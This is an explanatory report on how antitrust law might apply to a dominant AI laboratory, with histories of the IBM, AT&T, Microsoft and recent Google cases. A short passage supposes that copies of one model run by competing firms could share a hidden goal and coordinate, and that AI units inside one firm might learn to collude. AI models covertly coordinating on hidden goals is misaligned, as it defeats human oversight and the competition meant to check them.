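If the laboratory's lead grew so wide that no other model would do, the claim would be stronger, but it would still need a downstream market. A drug company, for example, might say that without access it could not compete with the laboratory's own AI-designed medicines. A developer that wanted the AI only to build a copy would probably fail, because a complainant seeking access to intellectual property generally has to offer something new. If a claim succeeded, the court would order the laboratory to share a very powerful system, which might remove its lead, as anyone worried about a singleton would want, but also spread the danger.

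### Changes of fact that would create a case

Exclusive chip contracts are the clearest example. Suppose the laboratory's contracts bar the main suppliers of advanced chips from selling to other AI developers. This case involves an existing market, for chips, and excluded rivals. A US plaintiff could challenge the contracts under section 1 of the Sherman Act without proving that the laboratory is a monopolist, though courts usually expect such contracts to close off about 40% or more of the market. A section 2 claim would require monopoly power, perhaps as a buyer. Article 102 also applies to dominant buyers.

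Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, does not consider exclusive purchasing a large risk at present, because most AI firms either lack the buying power to dictate terms to chip and cloud suppliers or belong to technology groups with their own computing supply. He worries more about suppliers that favour their own AI businesses. In October 2025, ChatGPT users brought a lawsuit of roughly this kind against Microsoft over a deal that made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. According to Berin and colleagues, the plaintiffs said the deal restricted computing supply, raised subscription prices and lowered quality. They could claim an injury because ChatGPT was on the market.

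The law is less clear if the laboratory buys an enormous number of chips, which it would say it needs for research. The US government accused Alcoa of buying more bauxite and water power than it needed, but Hand's ruling did not rest on that charge. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that overpaying for an input to keep it from rivals is illegal only if the company also sells its own output below cost and has a real prospect of recovering the losses later. Judges could not easily apply that test to a laboratory with no output to sell.

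A laboratory can also face a monopoly suit for cutting off competitors, especially if it used to supply them. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket with the fourth. It then refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it seemed to be giving up profit to damage a competitor.

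Slawson sets out the test that a federal court later drew from this case in the FTC's suit against Facebook. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival before, must still sell the product to similar customers, and must be giving up short-term profit for an anticompetitive end. On a strict reading, harming rivals must be the "only conceivable rationale". Slawson applies the test to a dominant cloud company. The company probably breaks the law if it has spare computing power but stops selling to every AI developer except its partner, but probably not if it moves the computing power to its own AI division and gets a much better model. If the model barely improves, the company can still say that it was trying to improve it, which may be a sufficient defense under the strict reading.

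A laboratory that withdrew its model from sale could say that the model had become dangerous, which might well be true. An American court that asked only whether this reason was conceivable would have to accept it. In Europe, the laboratory could argue that safety made the withdrawal objectively necessary, but it would have to prove that the step was proportionate. European law is also stricter about cutting off existing customers, or closing a product originally built for others to use, than about refusing to share something wholly private. Under both American and European law, a laboratory is legally safest if it never opens its system to anyone.

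### Making monopoly unlawful without fault

Since the 1960s, American reformers have proposed dropping the requirement of misconduct. Under a "no-fault" rule, the government could restructure a company for having too much lasting power, however the company gained it. Crane traces the idea to the economists who dominated American antitrust thinking from the 1950s to the 1970s. They believed concentrated markets lead to high prices and weak innovation, and that misconduct is hard to police, so the law should deal with concentration directly.

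The Neal Report of 1968 was written by a task force that President Lyndon Johnson appointed, led by Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago's law school. It proposed a Concentrated Industries Act for industries with at least $500 million in annual sales in which four or fewer companies had long held 70% of the market or more. Courts would reduce each large company's share to 12% at most, unless the company showed that this would sacrifice substantial economies of scale. Robert Bork, a member of the task force, dissented, and Congress did not take up the proposal. A second task force, under President Richard Nixon, declined on the existing evidence to endorse breaking up concentrated industries.

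Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act, introduced in 1972, would have made it unlawful to possess monopoly power. The bill presumed such power if a company earned more than 15% after tax on its net worth for five straight years, if rivals had not seriously competed on price for three years, or if four or fewer companies made half of an industry's sales. A company could have defended itself by showing that its power came solely from valid patents or that a breakup would cause a substantial loss of efficiency. A new commission would have examined seven industries, including computers, and a special court would have heard the cases. The bill never got out of committee.

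In 1979 a national commission set up by President Jimmy Carter to review the antitrust laws looked at no-fault monopolization again and judged it worth further consideration, but no legislation followed. By then many economists thought that large companies often earned high profits because they were efficient, and the administration that took office in 1981 was sceptical of antitrust intervention altogether. Businesses had opposed the proposals throughout.

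The law professor Marina Lao revived the idea for digital platforms in *No-Fault Digital Platform Monopolization* (2020). She argued that a platform's network effects (the service becomes more valuable as more people use it) and its stock of data may keep competitors out for many years, even if nobody can prove misconduct. Her proposal has not become law either.

If a laboratory sold its AI and won 80% of the market on merit, its monopoly would be lawful under current American law, but a no-fault rule would let a court order changes to it. A laboratory that kept its AI private would still fall outside these proposals, because it would have no sales to count under the Neal formula and no profits to trigger Hart's presumption. Hart's bill also banned monopoly power in general terms, but a court would still have needed to find that power in some line of commerce.

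The waiting periods would also be a problem. If an AI system's capability doubled every four months, it would double 15 times during Hart's five years of high profits, a more than 30,000-fold increase. A rule based on sales might make things worse, because a leading laboratory could avoid it by selling less and keeping more of its work in-house. To cover such a laboratory, Congress would have to base the rule on something else, such as the compute a company controls. Such a rule would be closer to safety regulation than to antitrust.

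### Whether AI will make antitrust ineffective

Crane thinks antitrust will fail against AI companies that do sell their products. He expects the leader to dominate because its products are so much better than everyone else's, which leaves courts no misconduct to stop. A judge can forbid a merger or a price-fixing deal, but Crane compares an order against technological superiority to "telling an elephant to stop growing". He argues that courts could break up Standard Oil and AT&T with little harm to consumers because the advantages of size ran out fairly early in those industries. If they do not run out in AI, a breakup might mean worse medicines and more expensive goods, and he doubts that voters would accept this.

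He also expects misconduct to become harder to prove. In one of his examples, the owner of an ice-cream machine on a beach tells its AI to maximise profit but never to charge less than it costs to supply one more ice cream. The AI learns to cut prices sharply whenever other vendors appear, until they stop coming. The owner never told the AI to exclude anyone, and nobody can fully explain how it chose its prices. American law treats low prices as predatory only if they are below some measure of cost, and the AI's prices are not. A company whose costs are mostly fixed, as in software, can drive out competitors this way without breaking that rule.

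This second argument is weaker than the first. An attempted monopolization claim requires intent, so it would be hard to bring over the ice-cream machine, but completed monopolization depends mainly on what the conduct does to competition. Under European law, the test is whether the conduct could exclude rivals. White & Case point out that the new EU guidelines also account for the development costs that efficient competitors in innovative industries may need to recover, which a test based on the cost of one more sale leaves out. Crane answers that such costs will be very hard to divide among hundreds of products that rely on the same AI. He may be right about pricing, but exclusive chip contracts and refusals to supply don't raise this difficulty, since people sign the contracts and the excluded companies know who turned them away.

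The forecast of extreme concentration can also be challenged. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025), which draws on testimony to Congress, calls the AI industry dynamically competitive and existing law adaptable enough to handle it. The close race among several developers in 2026 supports the first claim, as does Goldstein and Salib's evidence that followers catch up cheaply. Crane himself expects antitrust to survive for a generation or more, partly because businesses adopt new technology slowly. He thinks merger control will last longest, since companies must notify the authorities of large mergers and cannot merge unintentionally. But a company that can grow without limit eventually has no need to merge.

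These replies are good reasons to keep enforcing the law while several companies compete, but they do not answer Crane's point about superiority. If one developer's system became better than all the others, and stayed better without exclusionary conduct, American law would protect the developer's monopoly and European law would regulate only how the developer behaved.

### Counting firms and counting systems

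Courts measure concentration by the number of companies in a market and their shares of it, while the fear of a singleton is about who or what makes the decisions. Suppose ten companies each have a tenth of the market for AI assistants, and all ten run copies of the same open-weight model. No company has monopoly power over the assistants, and no one controls the supply of the model, because anyone can download it. Yet if the copies shared a hidden goal and could coordinate, they would act as a single system even though ten competing companies ran them.

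One company might also run several AI systems with different goals, each checking the others. A court would still see a single firm, and since 1984 the Supreme Court has treated a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one entity that cannot conspire with itself. Crane considers a rule requiring a dominant company to split itself into competing AI units, but he doubts it would help, because the units might learn to collude and the same owner would still control them all.

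## The cases against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft

Between 1949 and 2000 the US government asked courts four times to break up the leading company in telephones, computers or personal-computer software. Only AT&T was broken up, in 1984. Two of the other cases ended in a conduct remedy, an order that regulates a company's behavior without breaking it up, and one ended with no order. Scholars still disagree about how much these cases changed, partly because the industries were changing quickly anyway.

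### IBM

In the 1960s IBM dominated the market for mainframes, large computers that each served a whole company or government department. The Justice Department put IBM's share of revenue at about 70%. Even the cheapest IBM computer cost more than $100,000, and the price included software and help from IBM's programmers.

The U.S. Department of Justice sued IBM under section 2 of the Sherman Act on 17 January 1969, the last business day of President Lyndon Johnson's administration, and asked for a breakup. According to the department's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), it accused IBM of tying software to its machines at a single price and of announcing products that IBM had reason to believe it could not deliver on time. It also accused IBM of selling "fighting machines", models on which IBM expected unusually little profit, to keep customers from buying a competitor's.

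The IBM trial began in May 1975 and lasted six years. History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn* counts 30 million pages of documents and more than 950 witnesses, 87 in court and the rest by written deposition. Stapp (2020) writes in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* that by the time the trial started, more than half of the practices under attack involved products that did not exist in 1969. Feder (1982) reported in *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* that the government spent as much as $13.4 million.

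On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Ronald Reagan, dropped the case against IBM as "without merit". He did not deny that IBM might have a monopoly, but he told reporters that "it is not a violation of Section 2 to have a monopoly position". He found the evidence of unlawful acts very weak. The 1979 ruling that Kodak did not have to warn competitors about its new camera had already hurt the government's case, Feder wrote.

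IBM's market share fell while the case was pending, but the size of the fall depends on how the market is defined. *System Error* (Levy and Welzer, 1985) gives IBM's share of the American data-processing revenue of the hundred largest firms as 50% in 1968, 37% in 1972 and 31% in 1979. By 1983 it had recovered to about 36%. These figures include minicomputers and other products that IBM was slow to sell. In mainframes alone, IBM lost some ground in the 1970s to makers of compatible machines, but it still had 69% of sales in 1981 and 74% in 1983. The government had put IBM's 1960s share at about the same level, though its figure may not cover exactly the same machines.

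Levy and Welzer think IBM shrank on purpose. A company that expects a court to cut its market share has less reason to hold on to customers, so it may raise prices to profit while it can. A smaller share also helps its defence. They cite a study that found IBM mainframes were priced 30 to 40% above comparable machines in 1967, and they themselves found a 20% discount in 1981–83, when IBM expected to win. But the Justice Department began investigating in 1967, and none of the studies they cite measures prices before then, so this evidence cannot show that IBM raised its prices in response. If they are right, the suit was bad for customers but gave competitors room to grow. That would make it a poor antitrust case, though someone whose main fear is a singleton might accept the harm to customers.

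The clearest effect of the case, IBM's decision to price software separately from its computers, came from the threat of a suit. In December 1968, with a suit plainly on the way, IBM's chief executive Thomas Watson Jr. announced a task force to plan the separate prices. On 23 June 1969 IBM offered 17 programs for lease on their own. A few companies already sold ready-made software, but the business was tiny because most customers got their programs with the computer.

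Wu (2023), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, credits the suit with helping to create the independent software industry. IBM's general counsel had told Watson that the tie between software and hardware was a glaring violation and that IBM would lose if it had to defend it. Franklin Fisher, an economist who had testified for IBM, and two co-authors argued in 1983 that the company ended the tie mainly to save the cost of supporting customers, but Watson's later autobiography contradicted them.

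In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), an interview with two members of the task force, Williams said that IBM acted "primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit", had no positive reason to do it, and would have waited another five years if it could. IBM kept its operating systems, the programs that run the machine itself, in the price of the hardware. It cut hardware prices by only 3%, which caused an outcry among customers who now had to pay separately for other software.

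Stapp replies that computer companies are always bundling and unbundling their products, so IBM would probably have separated software from hardware anyway. Wu concedes that this is possible and names other causes of the software industry's growth, including the arrival of cheaper minicomputers and IBM's own System/360, a standard family of machines that could all run the same program. The insiders' testimony establishes why IBM acted in 1969, but not what would have happened by 1975 without the suit. Williams's remark about five years suggests that the suit may have hastened the change more than caused it.

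Wu's larger claim is about the personal computer. When IBM launched its PC in 1981, it bought most of the parts from other companies and licensed the operating system from Microsoft, then a small start-up, on terms that let Microsoft sell the same system to anyone else. Makers of cheaper compatible machines soon used it to compete with IBM. Wu thinks IBM's lawyers had made the company afraid of looking like a monopolist. By one account he cites, lawyers decided what people could say in meetings, and developers could not buy a competitor's computer to see how it worked. In 1986 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, offered IBM a tenth of Microsoft, and IBM declined.

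Stapp prefers a commercial explanation. Gates said in 1994 that Microsoft had insisted on keeping the right to license the system to others, and had charged IBM a low fixed fee in exchange. This explains what each side gained, but not why IBM, by far the stronger party, didn't push harder. The choice of outside parts is easier to explain, because the head of the PC project said that IBM's normal methods would have taken four years and he had promised a product in one. Fear of antitrust may well have influenced the licence, but the evidence is much weaker than for the 1969 decision.

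The suit also seems an unlikely reason for a refusal in 1986, because Baxter had dropped it four years earlier. IBM still had some reason for caution, because a 1956 settlement that Baxter had declined to end continued to restrict how it sold and leased its machines.

### AT&T

In 1956 AT&T's Bell System controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Its research subsidiary, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

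The government sued AT&T in January 1949, charging that it monopolized telephone equipment. AT&T's local companies bought only from Western Electric, and AT&T refused to license patents that rivals needed. The Justice Department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing companies.

The Department of Defense opposed this because it depended on Bell Labs, which had developed radar in the Second World War and ran a laboratory for nuclear weapons. The department helped AT&T get the case frozen during the Korean War. After a new administration took office in 1953, the Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". The Secretary of Defense then wrote to the Attorney General that splitting off Western Electric would be against the nation's vital interests. A government that relies on a leading AI laboratory for its weapons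 might protect it from a breakup in the same way.

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement with the government that a court approves and enforces. AT&T had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and to license later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

The decree did little to weaken AT&T's main monopoly. Its local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In 1974 Western Electric still had 82% of the equipment market.

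Outside telecommunications the results were better. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured them with patent citations. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, even when those are free to use, so citations from other companies show how much they were building on Bell's inventions. The study took Bell patents published before 1949, when the suit began. It matched 4,533 of them to 70,180 patents from elsewhere with the same publication year, the same technology class and the same number of citations up to 1949. It then estimated

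*citations*ᵢₜ = *α* + *β*ₜ · *Bell*ᵢ + *year*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *citations*ᵢₜ is the number of times other companies cited patent *i* in year *t*, *Bell*ᵢ is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for a matched one, *year*ₜ captures whatever affected all patents that year, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the remaining error. The coefficient *β*ₜ is therefore the average number of extra citations that a Bell patent received in that year.

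From 1949 to 1954 *β*ₜ stayed close to zero, which suggests that the matched patents are a fair comparison. It rose in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents, and returned to zero around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over five years citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. That is only one extra citation for every four or five patents, but many of the extra citations came from newcomers. Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell patents 32% more, while large, old companies cited them about 6% more.

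All of this increase came from outside the telephone equipment industry. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that free patents are of little use to a company that cannot reach customers, and AT&T still controlled the customers for telephone equipment, though not those in other industries such as electronics. In a case study of the transistor, they find that the suit helped the technology spread faster. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said that the suit allowed the independent chip industry to get started.

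The study measures the combined effect of the licensing and the ban on AT&T entering other businesses, which would be hard to separate. A start-up that built on Bell's electronics patents in 1957 got the technology free and also knew that AT&T could not become its competitor. Some of the 17% may therefore be due to the ban.

The ban also shaped software. Researchers at Bell Labs began writing the Unix operating system in 1969. AT&T took the decree to mean that it could not sell software as a business, so it licensed the source code to universities for small fees and offered no support. Users shared their own fixes and additions, and the University of California, Berkeley distributed its own version. After the 1984 breakup ended the ban, AT&T began to sell Unix commercially and raised the price. Programmers who wanted a free alternative wrote their own. The best known is Linux, which Linus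 Torvalds released in 1991.

That breakup came out of a new lawsuit, filed in 1974. Competitors had complained that AT&T used its local networks to shut out other long-distance carriers and equipment makers. Baxter pursued the case despite pressure from the Defense Department and others in the administration. AT&T agreed to settle in January 1982, on the same day that he dropped the IBM case. The settlement was a structural remedy, one that divides a company or makes it sell a part. AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and its long-distance business, and transferred its local networks to seven new regional companies.

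This remedy reduced the existing monopoly. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue dropped from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% ten years later. But each regional company kept a near-monopoly on local calls in its own territory.

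Telephone-related patenting by American inventors also rose by 19% compared with similar technologies in which AT&T had not been active, though the margin of error is wide, from 7 to 31%. AT&T and its successors filed 24% fewer patents but produced about as many important inventions as before. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated the industry, had already tried for decades to open it with conduct rules.

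A breakup lasts only as long as the authorities are willing to block the mergers that would undo it. After the breakup of AT&T, one of the seven regional companies, SBC, bought two of the others in the 1990s. It bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name, then bought BellSouth, another of the seven, in 2006.

### Microsoft in the United States

In the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on at least 95% of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors. Software companies wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and people bought Windows because it had the most software. A new operating system would have started without users or software.

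The Justice Department had already investigated Microsoft and settled with it through a 1995 consent decree. The decree barred Microsoft from charging computer makers for Windows on machines they shipped without it, and from requiring buyers of Windows to take another product. Microsoft could still add functions to Windows itself. In *United States v. Microsoft*, Economides (2001) describes the decree as forbidding bundling by contract while allowing it by technology. Microsoft soon built its web browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows.

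In May 1998 the department and 20 states sued again. They argued that Microsoft feared Netscape's browser, Navigator, because developers might one day write programs for it instead of for Windows, which would let people use any operating system they liked. Gates had described this danger in a 1995 memo. According to the complaint, Microsoft stopped computer makers from removing Internet Explorer and made deals with internet providers and Apple that kept Navigator away from users.

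Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft and in June 2000 ordered it to split into two companies, one for Windows and the other for Internet Explorer and applications such as Word. A year later all seven judges of the appeals court agreed that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly, but they reversed his order. Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy, had not properly explained his choice, and had talked secretly to reporters about the case while it was before him.

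The appeals court's reasoning matters for any young technology. Microsoft had argued that Navigator might never have become a real rival to Windows, but the court held that the government did not have to prove that it would have. The government had to show only that Navigator was a plausible threat and that Microsoft had engaged in the kind of conduct that could help preserve its monopoly. To break the company up, however, a judge would need clearer evidence that the misconduct had created or kept the monopoly. That evidence is hard to find when a company has destroyed a competitor early.

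By September 2001 the new administration of George W. Bush had stopped seeking to break up Microsoft. In November 2002 a judge approved a decree that barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for installing competing software and required it to let makers and users hide Internet Explorer. Microsoft also had to disclose how its own browser and similar programs connected to Windows, and license the methods by which Windows computers communicated with its servers. It was so late with the documents for those licences that the court extended the decree, which expired in May 2011.

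Windows still ran on roughly nine in ten desktop and laptop computers when the decree ended. Netscape did not recover. AOL had bought it in 1999, and by 2003 Internet Explorer had more than 90% of browser use. Internet Explorer eventually fell behind Firefox, which volunteers and a non-profit foundation built from Netscape's published code, and Google's Chrome, released in 2008. By then many people were using websites for tasks that had once required Windows programs, much as Gates had feared. Windows lost its majority if smartphones count as computers. In March 2017 the web-traffic firm StatCounter recorded more internet use from Google's Android than from Windows for the first time.

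### Microsoft in the European Union

In its own case, the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in March 2004 for abusing its dominant position. It found that Microsoft had tied its Media Player, which plays music and video, to Windows, and had withheld information that other companies needed to make their servers work properly with Windows computers.

The Commission ordered Microsoft to sell a version of Windows without Media Player, but did not require it to be cheaper than the normal version. By Microsoft's count, it sold 1,787 copies in Europe in the first nine months, against 35.5 million copies of the normal version. The ruling established that tying Media Player to Windows was illegal, but customers had no reason to buy Windows alone when they could get both for the same price.

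The duty to share information had more effect, but slowly. Microsoft first delivered incomplete documents, and the Commission fined it €280.5 million in 2006. It then charged too much for them, and the Commission fined it a further €899 million in 2008, later reduced to €860 million. In late 2007, after losing its appeal against the original decision, Microsoft agreed to provide the information for a single payment of €10,000. The developers of Samba, free software that lets Linux servers share files with Windows computers, got it on those terms within weeks. By then Microsoft had been the largest supplier of such server systems for years, with at least 60% of the market at the time of the 2004 decision.

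In a further case, over Internet Explorer, Microsoft promised in 2009 to show European users a screen for choosing among browsers. A software update in 2011 left the screen out, and about 15 million people did not see it for over a year. The Commission seems not to have noticed for most of that time, since it had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million, bringing the total fines to about €2.2 billion, which Microsoft was profitable enough to pay without much difficulty.

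### Whether the case made room for Google

In 2003, almost everyone who searched with Google used Internet Explorer on Windows. Microsoft could have made Google slower or harder to reach, or steered people to its own search page. It had already used its control of Windows against Netscape. Many supporters of antitrust therefore believe that the case saved Google, either because the decree restrained Microsoft or because years in court had made its managers cautious, as Wu says happened at IBM.

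At least one episode supports this directly. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista's built-in search tool made it hard to use a competing one. In talks with the officials supervising the decree, Microsoft agreed to let users and computer makers choose which search tool to use. A year earlier, though, Google had complained that a new version of Internet Explorer favoured Microsoft's search engine, and the Justice Department had rejected that complaint on the grounds that users could easily change the setting.

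Such settings can matter a great deal. Years later, a court examining Google's search monopoly found that about 80% of searches in Edge, Microsoft's newer browser, went to Microsoft's Bing, the default there. Some Edge users may simply like Microsoft's products, since people who dislike them can install Chrome. Even so, the figure is some evidence that control of the browser would have had some value to Microsoft in 2003.

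Those who credit technology point out that Google was already winning before the decree existed. In June 2000 it became the search provider for Yahoo, then one of the most visited websites. Microsoft relied on other companies' search technology until it launched its own engine in 2005, which suggests it had not understood how valuable search would be. Nothing in the decree stopped it from building a better engine sooner. After the decree expired, Microsoft promoted Bing heavily in Windows, but Google kept around 90% of searches worldwide.

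By 2011 Google had the better-known product, far more data on what people searched for, and its own browser and phone system, so Microsoft's failure to dislodge it then is weak evidence about whether Microsoft could have stopped a much smaller Google in 2002. But the earlier evidence is hard to dismiss. Google had the better search engine, and Microsoft wasn't seriously trying to compete with it in those years.

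Another version of the argument is that the case distracted Microsoft. Gates said in 2019 that without the case he would have concentrated more on phones, and people would be using Windows Mobile instead of Android. He had reasons to remember it that way, since it lets him blame the government for one of his company's largest failures. Microsoft had been selling phone software since the early 2000s. Apple then released the iPhone in 2007, which was much better, and Google gave Android to manufacturers free while Microsoft charged for its system.

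Most likely, Google would have been a strong company anyway, and the lawsuit removed one way for Microsoft to stop it. The 2001 ruling probably mattered more here than the decree. After it, any lawyer at Microsoft would have known that using Windows to cripple a promising young rival was illegal, even if nobody could prove that the rival would have succeeded. No one can say how often such legal advice changed a decision, because a plan that lawyers reject early may leave little trace.

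### Old monopolies and new markets

In three of the four cases that sought a breakup, the company kept most of its original market while other companies grew alongside it.

| Case | Share of the original market before | Share afterwards | What grew outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1969–82 | About 70% of general-purpose computers | 74% of mainframe sales in 1983 | Independent software, compatible PCs |
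| AT&T, 1949–56 | Over 90% of telephone equipment | 82% in 1974 | Electronics built on Bell patents, free versions of Unix |
| AT&T, 1974–84 | 92% of Bell's equipment purchases | 58% in 1986 | New equipment makers and long-distance carriers |
| Microsoft, 1998–2011 | At least 95% of Intel-compatible PCs | About 90% of desktops and laptops | Web search, new browsers |

Antitrust was not the only cause of the developments in the last column. The evidence for its effect is strongest for the free Bell patents, where a comparison group exists, and for IBM's separate software prices, where insiders explained their motives. It is weakest for Google and the compatible PCs. Still, conduct remedies and the threat of a breakup fairly consistently did more to help companies enter the next market than to end the monopoly that had led to the lawsuit. The one breakup that went ahead did both, although the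 local telephone monopolies survived.

The new companies also needed markets that the dominant companies had not already taken. IBM did not see how large the software business would become, AT&T was not allowed into electronics outside telecommunications, and Microsoft was late to search. These openings lasted for years. American sales of packaged software were only $5.9 billion in 1987, 18 years after IBM began to charge for software separately. A company with an AI system that could spot each new field and do most of the work of entering it might leave no such opening. A court that wanted to preserve an opening would probably have to forbid the company to enter the field, as the 1956 decree did with AT&T, and would have to do so before anyone knew which field mattered.

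## The cases against Google and Meta, and how long enforcement takes

Between October 2020 and January 2023 the US government filed two monopoly cases against Google and one against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It proved that Google had broken the law in internet search and advertising technology, but lost against Meta. It sought structural remedies in all three cases and got none. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts that record at 0–3. While the cases were in court, AI companies became serious competitors in search.

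### Google search

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020. They objected to contracts under which Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. The payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had violated section 2 of the Sherman Act through contracts that made it the default search engine. About half of all US searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Search engines improve by recording what people type and which results they choose, so the contracts kept competitors from getting the data they needed to catch up. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

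The government then asked Mehta to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, and to forbid nearly all payments for default placement. He refused both on 2 September 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), and ordered rules for Google's conduct that last six years. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its AI app, Gemini. It may still pay for default placement, but it may not require that its product stay in place for more than a year. It must give qualified competitors part of its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind its results, and some data on what users search for and click. It must also sell them search results and advertisements to use while they build their own systems.

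Chrome's default setting accounts for about a fifth of American searches, yet the government's own economist expected a sale of the browser to move only about 7% of the market from Google to its rivals. Mehta found that the illegal contracts had helped Google keep its monopoly, but so had good products and heavy investment. He could not attribute enough of the monopoly to the contracts to justify a sale. Chrome also relies on Google's computers and staff for sign-in, storage and security, and he doubted that a buyer could replace them without making the browser worse. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, but the case concerned only the American market.

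### How AI changed the search case

No witness at the original trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the hearing on remedies in spring 2025 did. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified at the hearing that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and Mehta thought chatbots were the likely cause. Cue saw no established search company that could seriously compete with Google to be Safari's default, but he thought AI companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity might.

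Competition from AI companies influenced Mehta's decision not to ban Google's payments for default positions, but he did not mention it in his reasons for refusing to order the sale of Chrome. MLex nevertheless reported that the arrival of generative AI was the key reason Google kept Chrome. The government's economist estimated that a payment ban could shift up to 31% of searches to rivals, though Mehta considered the figure speculative. He feared that a ban would badly hurt companies that depend on the money, such as Mozilla, and that Google might keep its default positions anyway and save billions. He was also more willing to allow the payments because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. He thought AI companies were already better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He said he would reconsider a ban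 if competition did not recover.

Mehta also wanted to keep Google from extending its power in search to AI, which is why the ban on exclusive contracts covers Gemini. He let AI developers apply for Google's search data, too. The government's draft arguably limited that right to companies planning to compete in search, so he reworded it to include companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. Chatbots need current web pages to answer many questions, and Google had earlier turned down OpenAI's request for a partnership that would have supplied those pages.

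As a result, an order against the dominant search engine may help the dominant chatbot. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini and 3% for Anthropic's Claude. A company that wants the data must keep it secure, plan to compete with Google and pose no risk to national security, but a large share of the AI market does not disqualify it. Mehta found fierce competition among AI developers and no model far ahead of the others, so he had little reason in 2025 to exclude companies with a large market share.

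Both sides have appealed. Google says it earned its dominance (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). The court will hear this case and the Meta case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). At a hearing on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after issuing his final orders, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations for sharing data were still taking so long (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

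### Google's advertising technology

Websites that sell advertising space use a program called an ad server to choose which advertisement to show, and an exchange to auction the space. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. The US government sued Google over both products on 24 January 2023. On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully acquired and maintained monopolies in both markets, and had illegally tied the two products together (Department of Justice, 2025).

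The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning advertisement and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP. The Department of Justice argued that conduct rules would require Google to act against its own interests and would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats". Brinkema rejected all three proposals on 2 September 2026.

National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* describes what the judge ordered instead. Google may no longer make access to either AdX or its ad server depend on using the other, and it must drop several auction rules that favoured AdX. One of those rules stopped websites from setting different minimum prices for different exchanges. The government's expert estimated that ending this rule alone would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%, close to what rivals charge. Google must also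 send AdX's bids to competing ad servers on the same terms as its own, and let websites take their data elsewhere. A monitor will have access to Google's documents, staff and source code. The order lasts six years, although the government had asked for 15.

Brinkema decided against a sale partly because it would take too long. AdX depends on systems with more than 100 million lines of code, and comparable migrations had taken five to eight years. Google could carry out the conduct remedies within 15 months. A sale that took as long as those migrations would have ended between 2031 and 2034, even without an appeal. The government had also failed to identify a viable buyer.

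In mid-November 2026, Google and the Justice Department were still working through the final judgment. They disagreed mainly about how long Google should have to make the changes and who should monitor it, according to Koenig's *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight* (2026). The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that Google plans to appeal the ruling on its ad server. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* had earlier estimated that a full appeal could take 18 to 30 months.

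### Why judges avoid breakups

Mehta and Brinkema both relied on the 2001 appeal ruling in the Microsoft case, which requires clearer evidence that misconduct created or preserved a monopoly when the proposed remedy is a breakup. This is hard to prove against a company that broke the law but also made a very good product, because nobody can observe the market share it would have had if it had obeyed the law. Brinkema acknowledged that the question was closer in her case than in Mehta's, since Google had unlawfully acquired its monopolies as well as maintained them. She still found that too much of Google's success had lawful causes, such as the advertisers its search business brought in, to justify a breakup.

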